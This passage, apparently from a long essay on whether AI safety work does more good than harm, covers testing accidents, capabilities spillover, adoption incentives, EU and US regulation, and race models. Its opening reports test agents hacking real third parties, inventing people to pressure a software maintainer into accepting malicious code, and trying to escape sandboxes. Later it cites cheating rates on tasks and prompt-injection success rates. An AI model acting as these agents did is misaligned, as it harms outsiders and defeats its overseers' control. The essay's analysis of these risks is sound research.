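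Anthropic at first blamed these accidents mainly on a faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which concluded that the models had explained away plain evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to finish an exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The model that had stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic had also discovered a fourth break-in, from January, and it admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of anything this serious.

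The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding.

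Later reruns suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the AISI test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that the model often continued even after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

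Some testers may not have had such an accident. METR (2026) reported finding no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests.

### Were the tests worth the harm?

These organisations behaved more responsibly than a developer that releases a powerful model without testing it. But Hugging Face would have been better off in July if OpenAI had not run its test, so the tests are worth running only if they prevent more harm than they cause.

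The known harm so far is modest: stolen passwords and data, some deleted records, and a lot of cleanup work for security staff. But the tests also showed that leading models would attack strangers to finish an exercise, which led to some major precautions. OpenAI paused part of its training on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. It also sets out rules for outside testers, who should seal the environment by default, check that each exercise has a solution, and tell the model what it must not do. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents any internet access.

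The tests shouldn't get full credit for this, because Anthropic later learned some of the same things in simulations, without endangering anyone. It recreated the Mythos 5 incident, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. In a separate experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. When it put this model in simulated versions of the OpenAI and AISI tests, the model tried to break out and attack other organisations.

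Simulations may not show how models would treat real people, though. The two newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The accidents provided evidence of how models act against real targets, which a simulation can't fully replace. But they are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had removed the normal safeguards. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these exercises.

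People also learned less from the accidents than they might have because some went unnoticed for months. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest break-in then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and added that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January break-in went unnoticed even longer, until August. OpenAI's openness about its own accident therefore did some good, because it led Anthropic to look for others.

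These incidents happened at skilled, well-funded organisations that had neglected some simple precautions. Anthropic could have checked whether the environment was really offline. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

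A weak safety group can't do much damage by testing a weak model, but one with access to a powerful model is more worrying. The possible harm from an accident depends on the model, while the benefit depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that testing a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 10 units of harm, and that a disaster after release would do 100. A good test with a 5% chance of preventing the disaster has an expected benefit of 5 units and an expected harm of 0.1. A poor test of the same model, with only a 0.05% chance of preventing the disaster, has an expected benefit of 0.05 units and the same expected harm, so it is worse than no test. If the poor tester also takes fewer precautions, an accident is more likely and the expected harm is higher.

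### How a safety method becomes a better product

Safety research can also cause harm by succeeding. A model that reliably does what people intend is less likely to do something dangerous by accident, but it is also a better product.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because a web page might continue that way. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and developers then train the first model to give answers the second scores highly.

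Guest and colleagues describe how a method like RLHF can speed up AI development. RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so users were probably willing to pay more for it, which gave OpenAI more money to train the next model. Useful products also attract competitors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's parent company Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" and shifted its focus sharply to AI products. Better models can then help researchers develop their successors, for instance by writing code.

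Some critics therefore see RLHF as a safety method that made the world more dangerous. Other researchers used it for purposes that had little to do with safety, such as writing better summaries. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, it used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible. A tester pretending to be an anti-AI radical asked this early version how to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but its answer shows that using RLHF to make a model helpful can increase the risk of misuse unless developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests.

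Defenders of RLHF can point out that it also gave developers a practical way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Companies had strong reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they would probably have found RLHF or something similar before long. If so, safety researchers made better products available only a little sooner.

The disagreement is mostly about how much longer companies would have taken to make models follow instructions without the safety researchers. A delay of a few months would make the second view more convincing, while a delay of several years would have given researchers much more time to prepare for powerful models. Models that follow instructions are very profitable, which suggests a short delay but doesn't prove it, because companies sometimes overlook ideas that seem obvious later.

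### Other ways to speed up AI

Safety work backfires if it advances AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. More capable AI brings new dangers, so safeguards need to improve faster than dangerous capabilities.

Safety discoveries can help researchers design more powerful models, as well as make existing products more useful. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal that the model is deceiving its users, but it could also show engineers how to build a better one. One group that enabled models to handle longer texts wrote that their work "would not have been possible" without ideas from interpretability. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

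Money meant for safety can also fund capabilities research. The two often need the same computers and experts, and reasonable people can disagree about which one a project is. A researcher who mainly wants to build a stronger model can therefore describe the project as safety work. Guest and colleagues think this is most likely when a funder gives out large sums without carefully defining the safety problem, and they worry about vague proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety.

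Finally, warnings about AI can make people want to build it. Someone who argues that AI could destroy humanity also implies that it could become extraordinarily powerful, and an ambitious listener may remember only the second part. According to Guest and colleagues, concerns about large-scale risks helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, "to varying degrees". Some critics go further, saying that people worried about AI introduced DeepMind's founders to each other and encouraged the founding of OpenAI, and that the resulting harm may outweigh all the good safety researchers have done.

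The founders' early warnings and safety research are good evidence that they were worried, but it is much harder to show that AI would have advanced more slowly if they hadn't been. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, which built powerful AI, so their effect on the pace of progress is only the difference between what they did at Anthropic and what they would have done if they had stayed. Large technology companies also had the money and the motive to build advanced AI without being told it was dangerous. All three companies do safety research, some of which might not exist otherwise.

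The argument is still worrying because a warning can have a large effect by inspiring only a few well-connected people. However, it's a better criticism of early campaigners than of someone who starts a safety project today. The three companies already exist, and so many people now hear about the power of AI that one more warning is unlikely to give them the idea of building it. A warning that persuaded a government to build powerful AI for its army would be an exception. For this reason, Guest and colleagues suggest that campaigners should sometimes avoid dwelling on AI's military uses.

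### Comparing the two effects

A safety project can be worthwhile even if it speeds up AI a little. A rough test is to estimate how much the project adds to safety, as a share of the progress others would have made anyway, and then do the same for capabilities. The project helps if the safety share is larger.

To see why, suppose that dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities research has made another T years' worth of progress at its present speed. A project that speeds up capabilities research by a share c brings the arrival forward to T / (1 + c) years from now. If the project also speeds up safety research by a share s, then by that date the safety researchers will have made

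T × (1 + s) / (1 + c)

years' worth of progress. Without the project they would have made T years' worth, so they are better prepared only if s is greater than c.

In a hypothetical example, a small group adds 5 units of progress a year to a safety field that would otherwise make 1,000, and 20 units a year to a capabilities field that would otherwise make 100,000. This increases safety progress by 0.5% and capabilities progress by only 0.02%, so the group does more good than harm even though it adds four times as many units to capabilities. The capabilities percentage is smaller because that field is so much bigger, as the spending figures also suggest.

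Now imagine a method that somebody discovers early, while the capabilities field is still small, and that every developer can use in every later model. It speeds up safety research by 3% and capabilities research by 5%. The table shows what happens if dangerous AI would otherwise be five years away:

| Project | When dangerous AI arrives | Safety progress by then |
|---|---|---|
| Small group adding 0.5% to safety and 0.02% to capabilities | 9 hours earlier | 9 days' worth more |
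| Early, general method adding 3% to safety and 5% to capabilities | 87 days earlier | 35 days' worth less |
| The same method, if others would have found it six months later | 9 days earlier | 3.5 days' worth less |

The early method leaves the world less prepared, even though it speeds up safety research. If other people were about to discover it anyway, most of the harm disappears. Critics of RLHF think it belongs in the second row. Defenders who think companies would soon have found it can reply that it belongs in the third. They might also argue that it belongs in neither because it did more for safety than for capabilities.

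A weak group is unlikely to discover a method as important as RLHF, so its weakness limits both the harm and the good it can do. But a project can fail this test even when both shares are tiny. A weak project could easily fail it, because it's much easier to see whether a method makes a model more useful than whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. A method that does almost nothing for safety may still spread because customers like the results.

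Estimating the two shares is difficult. Researchers can test whether safety training makes a model better at ordinary tasks, and when Zhang and colleagues tested the training described earlier, the model performed about as well as before. That is encouraging, but safety training can make a model easier to sell without raising its score on any test of ability. For example, a company might charge more for an assistant that has stopped resorting to blackmail, and spend the money on building a more powerful one.

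Safety work can also slow capabilities research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported significant delays to its most advanced research. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy earlier in the year, and in April it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month while it repaired those that were faulty or rewarded cheating. The repairs may later make up for some of the lost time, because exercises that can't be solved by cheating probably also produce more capable models.

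The formula treats a year of safety research as equally valuable whenever it happens, but later research may be worth more, because researchers will know more about what dangerous systems look like and may have better AI to help them. If so, losing a year at the end would do more harm than losing one now. Some people, however, think delay can be dangerous. If computer chips accumulate while AI research stalls, a later discovery could suddenly make AI much more powerful, and people would have less time to react. If they are right, a project that brings some progress forward might make the world safer even if it fails the test.

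Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and charities favour work that reduces risk without doing much to improve products. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour and training models not to seek more power than they need. Companies have less reason to fund this research, so charities that fund it are also less likely to pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

They also suggest that researchers could share results only with people who work on safeguards if those results would also help to build dangerous AI. This reduces spillover but makes it harder for others to find mistakes or build on the work. That is an especially serious problem for a weak group, which probably makes more mistakes than most and is less likely to catch them itself.

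## Does safety work reach developers who ignore safety?

A safety method doesn't reduce risk if nobody uses it, and the chance of adoption in the worked example was only 20%. Developers who are indifferent to safety won't look for safety methods. Uptake, meaning adoption by the developers whose systems create the risk, therefore depends mostly on how burdensome the method is for them and who is pushing them to use it.

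### Costs and pressures

A safety method may require extra staff and computers, delay a release, or make a model slower and more likely to refuse harmless requests. A company racing its rivals may mind the delay more than the expense.

Some safety methods, such as RLHF, improve the product enough to earn back more than they cost, so a company doesn't need to care about safety to want them.

The safety work least likely to speed up AI does little to improve products, so a developer that ignores safety needs someone else to give it a reason to adopt that work.

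Staff can supply it by threatening to leave, and customers by buying from a competitor. A business that lets an AI agent read its email doesn't want a stranger to take over the agent by hiding instructions in a message. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes December 2026 tests of such attacks by the start-up Gray Swan. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that publishing such figures will start a "race to the top".

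But customers push hardest for fixes to faults that hurt them. They have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Insurers could charge reckless developers more or refuse to cover them. This would work only if developers had to pay for the harm they caused and insurers could tell which developers were reckless. Even then, an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would lose no more in a $1 trillion disaster than in a $1 billion one.

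### A developer with a safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. People who want the developer to be safer can invent methods that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade or pressure it into accepting a bigger budget.

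The model fits a developer that takes the danger seriously but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a competitor a year behind would be worse. It can also fit a developer that cares little about the danger but wants to keep its staff. In the simplest case, the company agrees to safety measures up to a fixed total cost, and the worried staff choose which ones. An indifferent developer has only the safety budget that other people force on it.

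The system in the worked example has a 50% chance of being deployed and a 40% chance of failing once deployed. Suppose a small group has time to develop only one of two methods for it. The strong method cuts the chance of failure to 10% but delays the release by 26 weeks. The weak method cuts it to 36% but takes one week. Neither changes the chance that the developer eventually deploys the system.

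| Longest delay the developer will accept | Reduction in risk from the strong method | Reduction in risk from the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 2 percentage points |
| 30 weeks | 15 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The weak method prevents more harm if the developer will accept at least one week of delay but less than 26. Suppose the group doesn't know which developer will build the system, and each is equally likely to. The weak method then lowers risk more on average if there are more than 6.5 developers who would accept two weeks of delay for every one who would accept thirty. With eight who would accept two weeks and one who would accept thirty, the weak method lowers the risk by an average of 2 points and the strong one by about 1.7.

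A developer that accepts no delay would adopt neither method. To change that, the group would have to remove even the one-week delay or make the method improve the product.

Reducing the delay that the strong method causes could do far more good than either option. If engineers cut it from 26 weeks to two, the developer willing to accept a two-week delay would adopt the method, and the risk would fall by 15 points. A group that could not have invented the strong method might still write software that makes it quick to install.

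A weak method can also do harm by using up the delay a developer will accept. Suppose the developer will accept at most 26 weeks. The weak method takes one week and removes 2 points of risk, while the strong one takes all 26 weeks and removes 15. Staff who ranked the methods by risk removed per week would ask for the weak one first, because the strong one removes only about 0.6 points per week. The remaining 25 weeks would be too few for the strong method, so the world would have been safer if nobody had invented the weak one.

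Careful staff would notice this and ask for the strong method, but Redwood Research warns that the people putting pressure on a company often have other priorities or don't know which measures work. A company that wants to calm its internal critics will choose the measure that calms them using the fewest resources. Outside assessors will concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and regulators need rules they can check. The budget model is a poor guide here, because a measure can be popular and easy to verify without making anyone much safer.

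Redwood Research suggests looking for requests that a company is likely to grant and methods that work even if the company applies them half-heartedly. It favours AI control, which limits the damage a model can do even if the model is working against its developers, partly because outsiders can check control measures more easily than alignment. Redwood works on control itself, so it isn't neutral. One commenter liked the idea of cheap control techniques that companies could easily adopt, but worried that models are becoming good enough at hacking to attack the monitoring software too.

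### Developers who want to do harm

A hostile developer would refuse a safety measure that got in its way, but it might welcome a method for making AI obedient. Some critics of safety research therefore argue that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build a dangerous AI, and a truthful AI will give that user accurate advice.

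*The AI Alignment Paradox* (West and Aydin, 2024) argues that better alignment may make a model easier to corrupt. Teaching a model what is good also means teaching it what is bad. The more clearly the model separates the two, the easier it may be for someone to reverse its behaviour while leaving its other abilities intact.

They describe three general ways to do this. An attacker with access to a model's internal workings can alter them directly. Companies that keep their models on their own servers usually prevent this, but an attacker can still try to manipulate the model through conversation. The attacker can also have a second AI rewrite the model's answers to fit different values. A government that couldn't afford to train a chatbot might offer its citizens a foreign one and alter the answers before they reach users. Better alignment of the original model can't stop this, because the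 rewriting happens after the model has answered.

West and Aydin's article is an opinion piece, and they claim only that alignment *may* make a model's values easier to reverse. Defenders of safety work can reply that an aligned model should be compared with one that has no alignment training. A model that never refuses can be misused without being corrupted first, so an aligned model can be easier to reverse and still be harder to misuse. The paradox is more worrying for propaganda, where an attacker may want a model that is reliable and polite on every topic except a particular war.

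Another reply is that hostile developers can already read about the main alignment methods, so a small group adds little to what they can do. But they can take the part of a method that makes a model obey and leave out the part that makes it refuse. Obedience is easy to test, so even a weak group may get the first part right.

Making a hostile developer's AI more obedient could reduce the expected harm. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of escaping control, which would cause 100 units of harm, and otherwise carries out the developer's plan, which would cause 50. The expected harm is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 units. A method that cuts the chance of escape to 10% lowers this to 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. But if the developer would otherwise have found the AI too unreliable to use, the method raises the expected harm from zero to 55.

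These objections apply mainly to work on getting models to follow instructions and learn people's values, and on finding good and bad behaviour inside a model. They hardly apply to protecting models from theft, sealing off test environments or investigating accidents, since none of these makes a stolen model more obedient. Tests of dangerous abilities fall in between. They can persuade a company to hold a model back, but criminals could also use published results to find the model that is best at hacking.

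### What developers were doing in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows each company's overall grade and score, and its grades for its written safety framework and its efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe. A score of 4.0 is an A.

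| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking dangerous test results to its release decisions. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the institute attributes their ratings largely to China's regulations. That suggests law can improve the practices of companies that do little voluntarily.

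The grades are judgements about practices, and they don't measure how dangerous each company's systems are. They also partly measure openness. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, and Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit how it develops AI. The index only covers evidence up to 3 June, before the public learned about the summer's break-ins.

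The institute hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving, but the companies at the top have been retreating too, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Stanford HAI found that responsible practices were spreading, but more slowly than AI itself.

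Gray Swan's tests suggest that uptake of safety work varies widely even among rich companies. When a task allowed cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A company's results can also vary widely by type of fault, since Google also made the model that best resisted hidden instructions.

Safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download and change them. A user can train the refusals out of such a model, and the filters and monitoring that a company runs on its own servers don't come with the download. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were also generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones.

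Safety work on open models is still useful because many people who download them want to run an ordinary business. Kolter says such users want a model with reasonable alignment built in. Most have no reason to remove it, so even modest improvements could prevent many accidents. Those improvements will do little to stop someone who downloads the model to do harm.

### Laws that bind unwilling developers

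Laws can give an indifferent developer a financial reason to adopt a safety method it would otherwise ignore. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

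A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Even for a company that cares only about money, a safety method that costs €50 million would be worth adopting if it lowered the chance of the maximum fine by more than about 8 percentage points. The threat of losing European customers could justify a much larger safety budget.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic" risks to test them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing such a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer. But a regulator can't easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

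The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that developers of some of the most advanced models received requests about safety and security. More than 30 companies that had stayed out of informal talks with the regulator also received requests, but those were about copyright and training data. The law therefore lets the Commission demand answers from companies that ignore invitations, which the publisher of an index or a small research group can't do.

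Enforcement has not yet gone much further. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings over the summer's break-ins, possibly starting that month or in January. The act has exemptions for research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the act covers accidents during testing. If the exemptions cover these accidents, the law will have little force over some of the most dangerous things developers do before release.

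Illinois passed the first US state law requiring independent safety audits of the largest AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The annual audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, and according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the duty to have a safety framework begins on the same date.

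Most of the requirements apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller developer could ignore them. Each company also writes its own framework, so an auditor may confirm that a company has followed its framework even if the framework is weak. The Future of Life Institute found that existing frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits.

Some pressure may arrive sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House gave leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three proposed federal laws that would let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which would give insurers a reason to take an interest. Most of the Act's measures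 would not take effect for 18 months.

Auditors will need tests, which gives small groups a way to influence developers that would otherwise ignore them. If auditors adopt a group's test, a company has to take it seriously whether or not it cares about safety. But a poor test would spread just as widely, and companies that passed it could present the result as proof that their systems were safe.

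## Is it better for a careful but less capable developer to join the race?

People who can't get an indifferent developer to use their safety methods could build advanced AI themselves. They wouldn't need anybody else to adopt the methods, and if they finished first, they would have built the system that mattered most. But they would also give the indifferent developer a competitor.

### The joining calculation

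Suppose an indifferent developer is working alone on a system that has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer's system would have a 30% chance. If the careful developer joins, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The risk falls to

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

But competition may make both developers hurry. If hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the risk from each system, the total risk becomes 52% and the careful developer should have stayed out. Joining breaks even if hurrying adds 8 points. In general, joining helps if the added risk is smaller than the careful developer's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two systems' risks.

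| Careful developer's chance of winning | Risk from its system | Extra risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 8 points |
| 10% | 30% | 2 points |
| 40% | 45% | 2 points |
| 10% | 45% | 0.5 points |

A developer that is unlikely to win, or only slightly more careful than its rival, can easily do more harm than good by joining the race. But a developer with little chance of winning may worry its rival less. The result depends on how the rival reacts, which economists have tried to work out with models of races.

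### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

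If a team wins safely, it gets 1 and the losers each get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity" towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. At e = 0 the losers don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ / e. If the lead is large enough, the leader can choose complete safety. Otherwise, Δ / e is the highest safety it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

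In an example with invented capabilities and an enmity of 1, the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the runner-up has 0.3. The leader chooses a safety of 0.6, equal to its lead, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If a careful newcomer with a capability of 0.7 joins, the lead shrinks to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, even though the newcomer never wins. A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 would leave the risk at 40%, because the lead would still be 0.6.

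The newcomer causes this harm only because it would cut its own safety to win. If it always took full precautions, its score would be 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and if everybody knew this, the leader could ignore it. Such a developer would do no harm in this race, but it also couldn't win or directly affect the outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over teams of random capability. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

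| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

With full information, a third team raises the average risk by about 11 points, which would more than cancel the 8-point benefit in the joining calculation. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. When capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead, the risk is 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two.

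The race is safest when teams don't know each other's progress, because a team that is behind then has no special reason to gamble, and a leader with a close rival has no special reason to hurry.

All the teams in the model have the same preferences, so none is more careful by nature, and the model leaves out the main reason for a careful developer to join. Based on the model, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them, both of which are alternatives to joining.

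Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe a way to reduce the enmity. Every company promises to give a share of its profits to good causes if it wins. Losing then matters less, so companies take fewer risks to avoid it. Suppose the winner must give away half, and companies consider money going to these causes 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625. In the example where the lead had shrunk to 0.2, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.32, and the risk would fall from 80% to 68%.

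The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues found that companies often do better by signing, especially when the race is dangerous, so even a developer that doesn't care about safety has a selfish reason to sign. But a company that had just built the world's most powerful AI might be able to break its promise.

### When rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong's race, teams choose their precautions once. Real companies can watch each other and change speed, which sometimes makes restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that do this. In the model, a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn how to make AI safe. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. If it goes higher, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

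The companies care only about profit. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's improves. The threshold rises at a speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI. The outcome then depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead from the threshold:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can sustain |
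|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing, but not racing whatever happens |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example between these limits, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Both companies would earn more if they stayed on the threshold together. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. Although the difference is only 1.5%, a company that cares only about profit would keep racing.

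Safety work that makes the threshold rise faster therefore encourages pacing. If g rose to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and an effective hazard that stayed at 0.9 would rule out constant racing. But work that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can encourage racing. If g stayed at 0.5, cutting the effective hazard from 1.1 to 0.9 would make racing sustainable again, and cutting it to 0.4 would make permanent pacing impossible. The companies would race more because racing had become safer, much as a single developer may release a system because a fix has made it safer.

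Secrecy makes pacing harder. When companies can hide their newest models for a while, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing lasts only if new models come to light soon enough.

That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes races more dangerous. But the teams in their model can't respond to what they learn by slowing down together. Each team makes only one decision, so knowing that a rival is close gives it a reason to cut corners. If teams make many decisions over time, knowing that a rival has slowed down can give them a reason to slow down too. A careful developer that publishes its progress could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether its rivals are willing to agree to slow down.

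*Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes how a deal can fail even when the danger is high. In its analysis, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When they can't observe each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the other to give in.

These theories assume the competitors are already in the race, so they can't be used to decide whether one of them should have joined. But a newcomer hoping to negotiate a slower pace would need both a rival that fears disaster for its own business and a reliable way to check what that rival is doing.

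### What one more lab adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of competitors in a model of identical labs. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety and research on more capable AI. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but its speed adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share.

Gan asks how much safer an extra month would have to make the world before a lab would accept the delay. If N labs compete, each counts only 1/N of the danger it creates, and each also loses some of its chance at the prize by waiting. The delay must therefore reduce the total hazard by at least

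N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. For three labs, Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slowed every lab equally, nobody would lose ground, so the labs together would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%.

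| Competing labs | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capabilities | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A third lab raises the risk by 22 points, nearly three times what the careful developer could add in the joining calculation before joining did more harm than good. The increase comes entirely from faster racing, because Gan assumes that extra labs would add no danger if every lab kept to the same speed. A fourth lab adds only 6 points, partly because the labs have almost no computing power left to move into capabilities. A careful developer may therefore do less harm by entering a crowded race than by entering a slower one and speeding it up.

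Gan took the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%. A common rule would cut the risk from 75% to about 6%, or from 25% to about 4%. Gan's model also treats the labs as equally safe, which matters more here because the newcomer can't be more careful than the others. A catastrophe can start at any lab in the model, so even a careful winner doesn't protect the world from its rivals.

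The model's results are more encouraging for safety research that every lab can use. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. The labs would respond by racing faster, which would raise the risk to 66% and undo about a quarter of the gain. Someone who can improve safety methods for the whole industry may therefore do better than someone who starts another lab to use them.

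### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play a race for money, with each player running an imaginary technology company. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

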